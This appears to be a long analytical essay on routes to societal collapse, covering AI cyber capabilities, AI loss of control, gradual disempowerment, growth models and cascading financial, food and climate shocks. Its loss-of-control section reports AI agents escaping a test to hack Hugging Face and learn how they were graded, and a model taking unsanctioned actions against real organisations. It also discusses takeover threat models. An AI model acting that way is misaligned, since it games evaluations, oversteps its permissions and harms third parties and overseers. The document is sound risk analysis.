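AI has changed what attackers can do most visibly in cyberattacks. In April 2026, a model for the first time completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a hardened network with no deliberate way in. The newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in all 11 that finished. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

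*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing a test network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke in within 15.4 hours for $168. GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", which OpenAI defines partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

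The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular's more cautious assessment of the older model, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model's ability to evade detection had barely changed, at 52 per cent compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor.

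Attackers could also exploit flaws in the encryption that protects payments, messages and software updates. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards that the US agency NIST has published to resist quantum computers, so a replacement already exists. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Slower organisations will stay exposed for longer, and the companies warn that other laboratories are advancing too.

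Serious cyberattacks are already common, but none has come close to causing a collapse. NotPetya crippled companies around the world in 2017 and cost about $10 billion, roughly 0.01 per cent of that year's world output. Hackers cut power to some 230,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, and engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. To halve world output for a decade, an attack would have to do lasting physical damage in many countries or defeat every attempt at repair. Cheap AI agents make many simultaneous attacks more plausible, while repair still depends on engineers, spare parts and offline backups.

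### Losing control of AI

A system could also cause a disaster that nobody intended. Small versions of this happened repeatedly in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which had internet access in AISI's tests, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent).

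Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much lower rate of such behaviour, with only four cases in 481 million transcripts in which its models broke into outside systems. But most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to do so, so the rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves when it has the chance. Anthropic also used its own model to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

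AI models would need both the inclination and the ability to cause a catastrophe. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

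Models' limited capabilities are reassuring only until the models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Opinions about where AI will lead differ enormously. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will far exceed human ability, pursue goals, and very probably have the wrong ones, so building superintelligence with anything like current methods would be expected to cause human extinction. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted by ABC News, dismisses such scenarios as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that a sudden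 takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents are much less reliable than they are capable, but he expects that gap to close.

Sienicki and Sienicki help to locate the disagreement by listing six things that could go wrong in turn: the system's alignment with human aims, its evaluation, its containment, its governance, people's attempts to intervene, and preservation or recovery. A failure in one is not evidence that the rest will fail. The 2026 incidents showed failures of alignment and containment, but people did intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for the whole sequence.

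A calculation shows why that probability is so hard to estimate. If each of the six safeguards has a 30 per cent chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all six fail is 0.3^6, or 0.07 per cent. But a single cause, such as a race between companies, could weaken them all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a world in which each fails 90 per cent of the time, and that otherwise each fails 23 per cent of the time. Each safeguard still fails 30 per cent of the time on average, yet the chance that all six fail is now

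0.1 × 0.9^6 + 0.9 × 0.23^6 = 0.053

or about 5 per cent, roughly 70 times as high. Someone who thinks the safeguards are independent and someone who thinks they share a weakness can look at the same incidents and reach very different estimates.

### The case for defence

Defenders also benefit from new technology. If a defence stopped nine out of ten attempts, the yearly risk from the 1,000 actors above would fall from 9.5 to 1 per cent. Ten times as many actors would cancel that gain, so defences have to improve at least as fast as access spreads to keep the risk from rising.

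Vaccines are the main defence against pathogens. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that Covid-19 vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Regulators authorised the first fully tested one 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but a faster or deadlier disease would not leave that much time. Several governments aim to develop the next vaccine within 100 days, but if infections double every week, 1,000 become about 20 million in that time. Masks, clean indoor air and early detection work sooner because they do not have to match a particular virus.

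Software makers can fix a flaw in days, and AI can help them find it before attackers do, but users are slower to apply the fixes. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices facing the internet, about 50 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically takes to break in. They fully fixed only 54 per cent of these flaws. AI companies can also train models to refuse prohibited requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them in tests designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who could make ten independent attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10), which is why companies also monitor accounts and block users.

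Treaties have worked best for nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors can watch for nuclear fuel plants, which are large and hard to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Copies of an AI model are even easier to hide than such a programme. Even the nuclear agreements are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

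Because any defence can fail, some researchers want to measure how well countries would cope when one does. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a country on its vulnerability, its ability to respond to a shock and its longer-term ability to adapt. For cyberattacks, the indicators include how quickly organisations install security fixes and how many security professionals a country has. For biological attacks, they include hospital capacity and stocks of medicines.

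When Gandhi and colleagues applied the method to Australia, they found possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and screening of purchases that could help someone make a weapon. They could not judge whether the country was ready, because nobody has defined readiness. Much of their health data came from the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both then had higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked far below them.

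## Assessing the effects of AI on work and political power

People could also lose control of their societies without any attack or accident. If AI takes over most paid work, companies and governments will need ordinary people less, and may gradually stop serving them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that this could happen. The main opposing case comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

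### Why economies and states serve people

Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that none of these systems can run without human work. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so most firms have to please people who earn wages. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who treats them badly loses revenue, and the soldiers may change sides, as some did in Ukraine in 2014. Even harmful ideologies tend to die out if they ruin the people who believe in them.

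AI could weaken people's economic and political power. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI may be able to do those other tasks too. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind its enemies. People could therefore lose power without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

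Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state can make each other worse, so a healthy state may not correct a bad economy. A company that has replaced its staff with AI can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI, as tobacco companies once lobbied to protect cigarettes. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but the state they rely on for that income no longer depends on them.

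Being useful and being treated well are less closely linked than this argument requires. American slaveholders depended on enslaved workers but denied them basic rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan as evidence that states educate people whose work they need, but Paglayan argues that rulers often expanded primary schools after rebellions, to teach obedience. Conversely, rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of output on public pensions for people who mostly no longer work or fight. Pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners. Votes can evidently protect people who have little economic leverage, although no country has yet had most of its adults in that position.

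### The comparison with oil states

States that live on oil revenue are the closest existing test of how AI could affect political power, because they can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil-producing countries were 50 per cent more likely than others to have autocratic rulers. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, most of those with jobs work for the state, and in 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament.

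Oil may not have caused autocracy in these countries, since many were autocracies before anyone found it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries from 1800 to 2006 and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the profits. If they are right, the political effect depends largely on who collects the money. Private companies, most of them American, collect most of the revenue from AI, so few governments could fund themselves from it as Kuwait does from oil.

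States rich in oil or diamonds also differ greatly in how they treat people. Kuwaitis have little political power but live about as long as people in rich democracies. In Equatorial Guinea, where the same president has ruled since 1979, more than 70 of every 1,000 children died before age five in 2021, compared with about 20 in Vietnam, which was poorer. Norway was a democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. It saved much of the revenue in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident, and still taxes its citizens heavily. Botswana has held elections throughout decades of dependence on diamonds. In 2024, after diamond sales slumped, voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years, and it left office peacefully.

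These cases suggest that the money's effects depend heavily on the institutions a country has when it arrives. The comparison may still understate the danger from AI. Oil states need soldiers and police, and they fear their own people. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and benefits. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less reason to be so generous. But AI, unlike oil, might also help citizens organise, learn or earn a living.

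### The case that institutions will adapt

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which changed almost everything over several decades. The essay separates four stages: inventing a method, building products that use it, people deciding to adopt those products, and slowly reorganising work around them. Progress in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage.

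Safety concerns slow the later steps of putting AI to use where mistakes can do serious harm. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. People's habits also change slowly. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose its more powerful "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release.

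They also expect people to keep working. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that remain scarce, including supervising AI. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, use radiology as an example of a job that continues after some of its tasks are automated. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet American hospitals were still short of them nearly a decade later.

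Much of this is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which is also slow. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what people will do once machines can replace brains as well as muscles, even if that takes decades. *AI is not normal technology* likewise argues that a gradual impact does not make AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the period they describe, and they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself without people. Kulveit and colleagues have the opposite weakness, because gradual scenarios take uninterrupted AI progress for granted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out.

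The two sides disagree mainly about whether competition rewards human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect careful firms to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to be too unreliable to sell. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and shut down. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

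Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a harm. Lost political influence looks similar, because nobody can show which company's software made a vote count for less, whereas a crash has a date, a victim and a manufacturer. Skorburg adds that making AI reliable will usually mean rebuilding work around it, and worries more about that than about machines rebelling.

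### Predictions and the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. In mid-2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best people and the best AI systems too close to rank. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus then put the chance of an AI system winning the site's summer contest at 15 per cent. In September, AI systems took the top two places, the news agency AFP reported.

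The result of a single contest depends a lot on luck. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison in which ten professionals beat the ten best machines by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has therefore barely survived, and it will fail if the machines keep improving at anything like that pace. If they level off near the best people, it will look much better than it does now.

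The expectation that few intellectual tasks would resemble chess, where machines far surpassed people, has held up less well. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Narayanan and Kapoor now stress the difference between work that a computer can check, such as a proof, and open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents.

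Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about workplaces have held up better. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, as they expected. But the finding also fits the early stages of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which people supervise AI until competition removes them. Data on how often supervisors overrule the AI, and what happens to them when they do, would help distinguish the two accounts.

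Adoption also remains shallow. In a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited in Exponential View (2026), about 70 per cent of firms reported using AI, but more than 80 per cent of executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Jobs, pay and growth in 2026

American figures are the most useful because the United States is among the heaviest users of AI. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap equal to about 1 per cent of all American jobs. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from firms not hiring rather than layoffs.

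AI is one possible cause of recent job losses. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. But the decline in white-collar jobs began only five months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most firms to have reorganised around it. Interest rates had also just risen from near zero to about 5 per cent, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the labour market as a whole up to mid-2025. AI probably did not cause most of the early losses, but the continuing weakness in junior hiring is harder to explain without it.

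Workers' share of national income is also falling. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, a December 2026 article in the International Business Times, reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the records begin. The figure excludes the self-employed, which is one reason it is lower than Kulveit and colleagues' 60 per cent.

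Labour's share of gross income was about 58 per cent in 1970 and began falling long before AI. Economists have blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing dominance of a few very profitable firms. AI can also lower the share without replacing any workers, because gross income includes both the profits from data centres and the cost of renewing them as they quickly wear out. At the average pace since 1970, about 0.15 percentage points a year, the share would take more than 300 years to reach zero. Gradual disempowerment within a few decades would require a much faster fall.

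Productivity growth has so far shown little sign of a break from its long-run trend. Brynjolfsson, quoted in Exponential View, estimated early in 2026 that productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent, and argued that years of investment in AI were starting to produce gains. In November, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour in nonfarm businesses only 2.1 per cent above a year earlier, which is about the average since 1947. Measured productivity can also rise simply because firms hire fewer beginners. Executives' impressions of the gains are unreliable too. Best Practice AI (2026) summarises a survey of 750 executives in which the gains they perceived were larger than those the researchers could measure.

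Total output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, according to Axios, helped by consumer spending and investment in AI. A data centre adds to output in the year it is built, whether or not it later makes money. Strong growth during a construction boom is therefore weak evidence of how AI will affect the economy once the building stops.

### Models of growth

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of work that AI can profitably do by the saving on each task. Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, that using it would pay for 23 per cent of that, and that it would cut costs by 14.4 per cent:

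0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.7 per cent of extra productivity in ten years. The inputs describe the AI of 2024. If AI instead took over half of all work and cut its cost by 30 per cent, the gain would be 15 per cent, or 1.4 per cent a year, which would be very large by historical standards but not unrecognisable.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explain why even very capable AI might have a limited effect on growth, which depends on the parts of production that are essential but hard to improve. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of all work instantly and free, while the remaining 20 per cent still needs people and nothing can replace it. If everyone moves to the remaining work, output can rise at most fivefold (1/0.2). Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 8.4 per cent a year, after which growth slows again.

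These bottlenecks also protect wages, because people can charge a great deal for their part as long as nothing can be finished without them. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. If wages behave this way, decades of good wages would be weak evidence that they would stay high.

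The models with explosive growth remove the bottleneck. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) considered growth about ten times as fast as today's, or roughly 30 per cent a year, and found it plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, though they warned against high confidence. Today, extra machines are of little use without extra workers to run them. If machines are also the workers, a society can keep building more of both:

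Growth rate = share of output reinvested / (cost of machines ÷ yearly output) − share of machines that wears out each year

If a society reinvests a quarter of its output, its machines cost three times its yearly output and 5 per cent of them wear out each year, it grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or about 3 per cent a year. It could grow by 30 per cent a year if it reinvested half its output in machines that earned back their cost in a year, even if a fifth of them wore out annually (0.5/1 − 0.2). Shortages of land, power or permits could prevent that. The 2026 figures do not resemble this second case, but they would not do so until AI could do nearly all the work, including building the machines.

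### Whether this would be a collapse

Economic output could keep rising while people lose influence, so a loss of power would not necessarily mean societal collapse. Workers' income depends on both the size of the economy and their share of it.

| Total output | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 200 | 45% | 90 |
| 600 | 10% | 60 |
| 600 | 2% | 12 |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Relative disempowerment is a transformation, although many people would consider it a catastrophe if it were permanent.

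Absolute disempowerment is harder to classify. If an economy grew sixfold while workers' earnings fell to a fifth of their former level, it would pass most tests of continuity because output had not fallen. It could still fail Steel and colleagues' test if most people could no longer get food or shelter, which would depend on who owned the machines and what the government provided. Mass deaths would make it a collapse under any definition based on population.

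### From lost wages to collapse

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could displace workers and leave people unable to afford basic needs. A government that redistributed the gains from AI would interrupt this sequence, so the danger is much greater if the government also runs out of money.

Suppose a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. Output is 100, of which wages are 60 and profits 40, so it collects 24. If wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 70, it collects 19.5, or 19 per cent less, just as more people need help. If half of the extra profit goes to foreign companies that pay it no tax, revenue falls by 28 per cent.

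The government could recover the 19 per cent by raising the tax on profits to about 21 per cent, or without a tax rise if output grew by 23 per cent. The fiscal danger is therefore greatest where AI replaces many workers without making the economy much larger, and in countries that import their AI. Very productive AI creates more wealth to share, but also more conflict over who gets it.

A government short of money has to cut services, borrow or print money, and people who lose services become less willing to pay taxes and obey laws. Unemployed graduates would help organise the discontented, as Turchin's theory predicts. Yet few past crises ended in collapse, and an automated police force could suppress unrest that would have toppled an earlier government. Such policing would make collapse less likely and citizens' loss of political power more permanent.

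Venezuela is a recent, extreme example. Oil provided about 95 per cent of its export earnings when the price collapsed in 2014, after years of mismanagement. Economic output fell by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than 7 million of some 30 million people left. The government kept the army's loyalty and survived. Norway lost oil revenue in the same price collapse, but its economy slowed only mildly because it had savings and other tax revenue.

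The earliest warning would probably appear in tax records. If wage-tax receipts lagged well behind output for several years without a cut in tax rates, the state would be losing its financial dependence on workers. Junior hiring might weaken first, but it also falls in ordinary downturns. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These would measure AI's influence more directly, but no statistical agency regularly publishes either. The next sign would be a government borrowing to pay for benefits while the economy grew. A more serious one would be a government that could afford the benefits and cut them anyway, without fearing the next election.

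## Assessing climate, food and financial shocks that spread

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three-quarters while most others kept growing, so Venezuelans could move abroad and send money home. The same loss would have killed far more people if it had also struck Venezuela's neighbours and trading partners. Some shocks reach many countries at once, such as when a drought hits several continents in the same year, or when a failure in one system causes failures in others that depend on it (a cascade). Collapse here again means that 15 per cent of humanity dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

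### How failures pass between networks

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each node (a station or computer) is randomly linked to others in its own network and depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main group of linked nodes in its own network.

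If a storm destroys some power stations, the computers they supplied shut down, which cuts other computers off from the core of their network. Those computers fail too, along with the power stations they controlled, and the power network breaks up further. Failures keep spreading between the two networks until a stable core remains or both have failed completely.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial shock, k the average number of links per node, and c the share of all nodes still working at the end. The model's equations then reduce to

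One network alone: c = p(1 − e^(−kc))

Two interdependent networks: c = p(1 − e^(−kc))²

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has at least one link to the core. In the interdependent pair, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the chance is squared. The only solution is c = 0 when p is below 1/k for one network or below 2.4554/k for two. With four links per node, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.61, so a single network keeps a core until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, while the pair fails at 39 per cent.

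| Nodes lost in the initial shock | Still working: one network | Still working: two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0 |
| 70% | 9% | 0 |
| 76% | 0 | 0 |

As the initial loss increases, a single network shrinks gradually, but the pair of interdependent networks goes from 37 per cent working to nothing when that loss rises by one percentage point. An operator judging the danger from earlier, smaller failures would badly underestimate it. Pairs of networks with a few highly connected hubs do worse still. Hubs help a single network withstand random losses, but in a pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner.

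The model leaves out most of what people do in an emergency. It includes no repairs or backups, whereas real hospitals have generators and phone masts have batteries. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) found that if few enough nodes depend on the other network, the abrupt failure becomes gradual. The result also depends heavily on the number of links. With ten links per node instead of four, the pair survives until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes (1 − 2.4554/10), the same share as a single network with four links per node. Extra links within each network therefore reduce the fragility caused by total dependence on another network.

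### When links help

Links between countries can also spread a loss thinly enough for everyone to survive it. Suppose ten countries can each absorb a loss of 10. A loss of 50 would ruin an isolated country, but if all ten share it equally, each loses 5 and none fails. A loss of 150 would also ruin only one country if that country were isolated, but if all ten share it equally, each loses 15 and they all fail.

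Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found much the same pattern in a model of banks that lend to one another, in which dense links made small shocks less dangerous and large ones more dangerous. Sharing is also useless if all ten countries lose 15 at the same time, so a common cause is much worse than a local one.

There is good historical evidence that sharing losses between regions helps, at least with local shocks. Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson (2010) studied colonial India and found that poor rains caused far fewer deaths in a district once the railway had reached it. Most shocks are local, so a more connected world probably suffers fewer disasters overall. It may also be more likely to suffer a global one, depending on how often losses exceed what all regions can absorb together.

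### Synchronous failure and polycrisis

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) argue in *Synchronous failure* that crises spanning several systems are becoming more likely because the world economy is growing relative to the natural systems it uses, its parts are exchanging goods, energy and information faster, and its institutions and technologies are becoming more alike. Stresses then build up slowly in several systems until each reaches a breaking point, and the resulting crises combine and spread. Because one tightly connected system now covers the planet, fewer unaffected societies would be left to help rebuild.

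They accept that connections also speed up repairs and that crises often prompt useful innovation, but argue that nobody can know whether solutions will outpace problems. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. They define a crisis carefully enough for researchers to list every one in the past century and look for a trend, yet they illustrate the theory with only two cases, both from 2008.

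*Global Polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2023) defines a polycrisis as a set of crises in different global systems that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Crises can become entangled because they share an underlying stress, because one sets off another, or because each makes the other worse. Homer-Dixon acknowledges a backlash against the word, and the historian Niall Ferguson called polycrisis "just history happening".

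Ferguson's objection is partly a statistical one, since independent shocks sometimes cluster by chance. The world has had three very large shocks in seven years: Covid-19 in 2020, Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the war in the Gulf in 2026. If such shocks arrive at random, on average once a decade, any given seven-year period has about a 3 per cent chance of containing three or more. But a century contains 14 such periods, so the chance that at least one of them does is

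1 − 0.966^14 = 0.38

A cluster of crises like the present one is therefore weak evidence that they are entangled. Researchers need to show how one crisis contributed to another, and nobody has shown that Covid-19 led to either war.

Global downturns have not obviously become deeper either. World output fell by about 15 per cent between 1929 and 1932, but by only about 1 per cent in 2009 and 3 per cent in 2020, when countries depended on one another much more. Governments had learned from the 1930s, so the smaller falls suggest that policy has improved at least as fast as the danger has grown, not that economic links are harmless.

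### The financial crisis of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a clear modern example of a cascade. Banks had bundled American home loans together and sold claims on them around the world, which made it hard for investors to know who would bear the losses. Many banks had also borrowed almost all the money they invested. A bank with $3 of its own money for every $100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 3 per cent of their value, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers was close to that ratio. When it failed in September 2008, banks and companies stopped dealing with partners whose finances they could no longer judge. World trade fell by about 12 per cent in 2009.

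Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the 2008 crisis a financial-energy crisis. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 by midyear. Many of the riskiest home loans were in distant suburbs where people drove for hours to work, so expensive petrol may have pushed more borrowers into default. They admit that researchers disagree about the trigger. American house prices had been falling since 2006, and several lenders had already gone bankrupt in 2007, so oil prices probably made the crisis worse but did not start it.

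Central banks stopped the cascade by supplying trillions of dollars, and governments took over failing banks and companies. Some countries still suffered badly, including Greece, which lost about a quarter of its output. That counts as a severe economic collapse if the threshold is a fifth, but it was far from a global collapse.

A rescue like this works because a financial crisis is largely a failure of trust. The factories, farms and workers are still there, and a central bank can create the missing money within hours, though it can't create wheat or oil. Rescues also add to public debt, which limits the next one. In rich countries, public debt rose from about 70 per cent of output in 2007 to about 110 per cent in 2024, partly because of the rescues in 2008 and 2020. A financial crisis could more easily bring down the world economy if investors stopped trusting the governments meant to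 end it.

### Harvests that fail together

Food prices nearly doubled between 2006 and the middle of 2008. Homer-Dixon and colleagues attribute this to bad weather, the use of crops for fuel, expensive oil and bans on food exports. After a 50 per cent price rise, a family that had spent 60 per cent of its income on food would need 90 per cent to buy the same food, while one that had spent 10 per cent would need 15. A shortage that is a nuisance in rich countries can therefore cause hunger in poor ones, where malnutrition did rise temporarily.

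Trade can make a modest harvest failure much worse for importers. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If the harvest falls by 10 per cent and people at home eat as much as before, exports fall by half. Other exporters can normally fill the gap, but not if their harvests have failed too.

Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) estimated the chance that the four largest maize exporters, which supply 87 per cent of the maize traded between countries, all lose more than 10 per cent of their harvest in the same year. This chance is close to zero in the recent climate, 7 per cent a year after 2 °C of warming and 86 per cent after 4 °C. At 7 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such year in a decade is 52 per cent (1 − 0.93^10).

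The losses at 4 °C are measured against recent harvests, so the 86 per cent figure mostly means that harvests would be permanently smaller, with no sudden shock in most years. Farmers could reduce the damage by planting more heat-tolerant maize or growing it further north. The calculation covers only maize, and wheat and rice do not always fail in the same years.

After a poor harvest, the world could draw on cereal stocks and animal feed. Cereal stocks equal about 30 per cent of a year's use, though China holds a large part of them. Farmers feed about a third of the world's cereals to animals, so using less than a third of that feed for people would make up for a 10 per cent shortfall. It is much less certain that this grain would reach the hungry, because people who buy meat can usually outbid them. When several harvests fail, most of the danger comes from how governments and markets share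 the loss.

The worst known case happened in 1876–1878, when an exceptionally strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world, brought drought to India, China and Brazil. The famines and accompanying diseases killed perhaps 30 to 60 million people, or 2 to 4 per cent of the world's population. India kept exporting grain to buyers who could pay more. Even with almost no international relief, the death toll was well under a third of the collapse threshold, and the Chinese and British Indian governments survived.

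Estimates of famine after a nuclear war suggest that a harvest failure several times as deep, lasting years, could cross the threshold for collapse. No weather pattern in recorded history has done that.

### Climate change as a cause of collapse

Climate change unfolds more slowly than a bank failure, but it can make many other shocks more frequent. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Climate Endgame* that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes. They give several reasons for concern: climate change contributed to the fall of earlier societies, it could trigger other disasters such as war, its many indirect effects could combine into a system-wide failure, and it could leave survivors of some other catastrophe unable to recover. They add that the risk depends on how societies respond, so warming could do enormous damage without being extreme.

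*Climate Endgame: Exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (Kemp et al., 2022) maps places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, which now make up 0.8 per cent of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara. About 30 million people live in such places today, and about 2 billion would by 2070 in a scenario with high emissions and rapid population growth. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that this scenario is implausible because it assumes no climate policy and heavy reliance on coal even in 2100. The 2 billion figure is therefore better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

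#### How much warming to expect

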